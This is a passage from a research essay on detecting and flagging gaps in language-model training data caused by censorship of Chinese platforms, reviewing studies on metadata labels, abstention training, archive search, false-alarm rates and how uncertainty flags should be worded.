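Refusals by Chinese models vary too much from one model to another to be a good source of labels. Naseh and colleagues gave QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, the 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 had censored and got only 13 clear refusals, most of them about Tiananmen.

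An archive can also supply some of the missing text. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) suggests that a model might catch up quickly. The researchers filtered the programming language Rust out of the training text of a model with 7 billion weights, then continued its training on unfiltered text. At first, 17.6% of its Rust programs compiled, compared with 44.7% for a model that had trained on Rust all along. After 500 million more tokens, the figures were 37.4% and 41.1%. At three points along the way, the filtered model had trained on only 13% to 28% as much Rust as the other model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

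Rust has a lot in common with other programming languages, though, which the model had already learned. A model trained on accounts of a hundred other protests would still need somebody's post to learn that the police in this town brought dogs.

### Labelling text by source and date

Web pages in training data normally aren't labeled with their source. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, points out that models seldom see several documents on the same subject together. To notice a contradiction, they have to rely on what they have already learned, which isn't clearly linked to its sources. The paper suggests that training with source labels might help.

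*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts each page's web address before its text for most of pretraining, then leaves the addresses out at the end so the model also works without them. The addresses seem to help mainly by grouping pages from the same source. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained this way on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary one trained on 100 billion, while labels for topic or quality did not noticeably speed up training.

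A model trained with source labels might learn that some news sites never report strikes. If everything it had read about a town came from such sites, it would have a reason to doubt that a lack of reported strikes meant there were none. Nobody seems to have tested this, but Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, tested whether models can use labels to keep facts about different places apart. They trained models on English-language news labelled with its web address, country and continent, and asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. They counted how often changing the country shifted the model's preference towards the right answer for both countries.

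When the models were given the country at question time, those with 3 billion weights changed their answers as they should have 24.1% of the time if trained with labels and 21.4% if trained without them. For models with 1 billion weights, the rates were 7.8% and 6.0%. The labels helped a little, by 2.7 percentage points in the larger model and 1.8 in the smaller one, but most answers still didn't change as they should have.

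Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested them on artificial languages and found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring hidden context from a short prompt. This could affect people who ask chatbots about a protest, since they usually write short prompts.

Dates would be useful for a different reason, since an interruption in a forum's posts could show when something happened. But a crawler records when it copied a page, not when somebody wrote it. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve models on text collected up to successive years, and note that a page crawled in 2015 may date from the 1990s. Crawl dates were enough for their purpose, which was to keep later information out, but someone looking for three quiet days in a town's forum would need the dates printed on the posts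 themselves.

The most direct label would be a placeholder token in place of each deleted post. A developer could insert these tokens into archived forum threads, then train one model with them and another without. This would extend Rathi and Radford's second method to real censorship, at least on platforms with a record of deleted posts.

### Training a model to abstain

Abstention training relies on the model's own uncertainty, so it doesn't require a list of deleted subjects. Models do seem to assign lower probability to descriptions of events that are absent from their training text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on text from 1700 to 1913 and measured its surprise, or how improbable it found a description, for 2,344 historical events. Surprise rose for events after 1913 but stayed fairly flat for a modern Llama model.

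In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested a small model trained only on classical Chinese. They gave it 92 descriptions of real events, 92 of invented ones, and 92 that added an invented detail to a real event, such as a famous poet presenting the emperor with the art of flying. Average perplexity, another measure of surprise, was 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the mixtures. A question about a deleted protest in a town the model knows resembles the mixtures, so the model's perplexity might reveal the gap despite the familiar name.

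It would register an invented protest in the same way. Without further training, it probably wouldn't tell the user about either. The classical Chinese model used phrases such as "it is not known" in 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar questions and 8.3% of its answers to familiar ones. It had apparently learned them as polite expressions, because officials in old texts often say "this foolish minister does not know" before explaining the matter in detail. The researchers call this difference only suggestive, since it comes from a single training run. But none of the eight models they tested, in three languages, had learned to express uncertainty when it was warranted.

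Developers therefore have to reward a model for saying "I don't know". In the simplest scheme, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" earns c points, where c is between 0 and 1. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average, so it should answer only when p is greater than c.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that standard training methods often fail to produce this behaviour. Early in training, a model is usually wrong, so abstaining pays better. Once it nearly always abstains, it produces too few right answers to learn from and never recovers. They replaced the average score with

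(1 − c) log P(right) + c log(1 − P(wrong))

The first logarithm falls without limit as right answers become rare, so training still strongly pushes a model that always abstains to attempt answers. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

Other groups have dealt with excessive abstention differently. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search the web, and rewards refusal more on questions they are likely to get wrong. The reward shrinks if the model refuses too often across a batch. *KARL* (2026) says earlier methods of this kind still lead to too many refusals and lower accuracy.

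A model trained on mathematics may not abstain correctly when asked about a shoe factory. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which abstention learned from example answers carried over poorly to new subjects. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions and found that training for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average. Arora and colleagues list six kinds of unanswerable question in that benchmark, including false premises and facts that nobody knows, but not questions whose sources had been deleted.

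The answer key is a bigger obstacle. Censors can't remove the correct answer to a mathematics problem. But if a developer builds questions about Chinese towns from the surviving corpus, the key will list "there was no blockade" as the correct answer. Training would then reward a confident denial more than "I don't know" and penalize the model for saying that there was a blockade, so the model would become more certain of what the censor wanted it to say.

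Even with a good answer key, abstention gives the user less information than a flag, because "I don't know" is the right answer about a deleted protest, an invented one, and a bus station clerk's birthday. A developer could still use abstention to decide when the model should look for evidence of deletion, then use that evidence to decide what the model says next.

### Searching uncensored sources

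A chatbot can look for that evidence when somebody asks a question. It could search an archive such as China Digital Times as well as the open web, compare what it finds with official reports, and tell the user if the archive has an article that censors removed. The flag would be based on a specific document that the user could read. Nobody seems to have published a test of a system like this.

Related tests show one thing that can go wrong. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) gave models a large set of invented documents and asked about facts that the documents contained and facts that they didn't. The table shows some of the results:

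| Model | Right when the fact was there | Made something up when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 96.7% | 2.1% |
| GLM-4.6 | 93.8% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95.1% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.3% | 38.8% |

Newer models have since surpassed these, but GLM-4.5 did much better than its successor, GLM-4.6, so a newer model isn't automatically safer. If an archive has nothing about the ring road, a model of the last kind might report a deleted article that the archive doesn't contain.

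The archive and the official report may also contradict each other. A developer could test how a model chooses between them with the method of *Whose Facts Win?* (2026). *Whose Facts Win?* gives models equally plausible, conflicting claims and changes only whether they come from a government, a newspaper or social media. If a model reliably prefers government sources, finding the residents' posts won't change its answer much.

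The archive also has to contain something about the event, which is much more likely for a national scandal than for a blockade in a provincial town.

### Three false alarms for every real one

Suppose people ask a chatbot 10,000 questions, and 200 of them concern a gap in its training data. A flagger that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest raises 160 correct flags and 490 false ones. Only about 25% of its flags are right, and it still misses 40 questions it should have flagged.

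The share depends heavily on how common gaps are and how often the flagger is wrong:

| Questions that touch a gap | Other questions wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 200 | 1% | 160 | 98 | 62% |
| 20 | 5% | 16 | 499 | 3% |
| 20 | 1% | 16 | 100 | 14% |

Most people never ask about censored events, so the lower rows may be closer to ordinary use. Users who keep seeing a warning when they ask about recipes and train times will learn to ignore the warnings.

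A developer can make a larger share of the flags correct by running the flagger only where gaps are likely. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 questions concern local events in places with heavy deletion, and these 500 include 150 of the 200 gaps. The same flagger, run only on those 500, would raise 120 correct flags and about 18 false ones, so 87% of its flags would be correct, but it would miss 80 gaps instead of 40.

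That calculation is probably too optimistic, because the remaining 350 questions are also about local events in the same places and would be hard to distinguish from the 150. If the flagger wrongly flagged 30% of those 350, it would raise 105 false flags, and only 53% of its flags would be right. That may still be acceptable if the flag is short and modestly worded.

Nobody can measure these rates for real deletion without a list of what censors removed. Researchers could estimate them by deleting known events from a corpus, but a flagger might do better on those deletions than on real ones, since censors don't publish their filters.

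### What a flag should say

A useful flag is specific about what information the model has, what it lacks, and why. A flag on every answer about China would be accurate but nearly useless. Asked about the blockade, a model might instead reply: "I haven't found any report or other evidence of a blockade there, but Chinese platforms often delete posts about local protests, so I can't conclude much from that. A newspaper in Hong Kong might have covered it."

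The reply gives the general reason for doubt without claiming that censors deleted posts about this town. If the model had found a removed article in an archive, it could say so and name the article. If the model knew about the event but its developer had told it not to discuss it, the honest reply would be to refuse, because blaming the training data would misrepresent suppression as a gap in the data.

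The wording of a flag affects whether people notice it. In their study of classical Chinese, Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which 404 people answered questions with help from an AI system. When the system wrote "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

Flags can also mislead people into believing in events that never happened. In the earlier example with 1,000 towns, even if only 5% of protests left a report, about nine in ten of the towns without a report had no protest. A flag should therefore return the user to roughly what they would have believed without checking the corpus. A flag that suggests a cover-up would be wrong about most of the towns without a report.

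Models already tend to accept events that a question presupposes. *PhantomBench* tested six models on more than 60,000 invented names, including a "Dock Hill miners' strike". The models supplied false information 16.2% of the time when asked whether the named thing existed, and 33.4% when asked what it meant. A question like "Why did censors delete reports of the Dock Hill strike?" presupposes both the strike and the deletion, and would probably be even harder for models to handle.

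The benchmark counts a name as invented if it never appears in a public corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens. The name of a real strike would also count as invented if censors had deleted every mention of it. A model that flagged possible deletion whenever it found nothing about a strike would flag both the real strike and an invented one, and without other evidence it would have no basis for telling them apart.

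Telling a model that its sources are incomplete may also encourage it to fill them in. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) deliberately prompts models to propose events missing from historical accounts. One technique is to refer the model to a nonexistent section of examples, which encourages it to supply the missing material. A developer's instruction that "reports of protests have been removed from your training data" might have a similar effect, so a test of whether models flag gaps should also count how often they invent details when they do.

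Archives don't remove this risk, because deleted posts can be false. In July 2011, a rumor spread that Jiang Zemin had died, and most of the Weibo messages about him were deleted. He lived for another eleven years, so a model that treated deletion as a sign of truth would have wrongly concluded that he was dead.

People could exploit the same mistake. Someone could invent a massacre, ask a chatbot about it, and post its reply that censors may have removed the reports. The reply would be harder to misuse if the same sentence included "I have no evidence that this happened."
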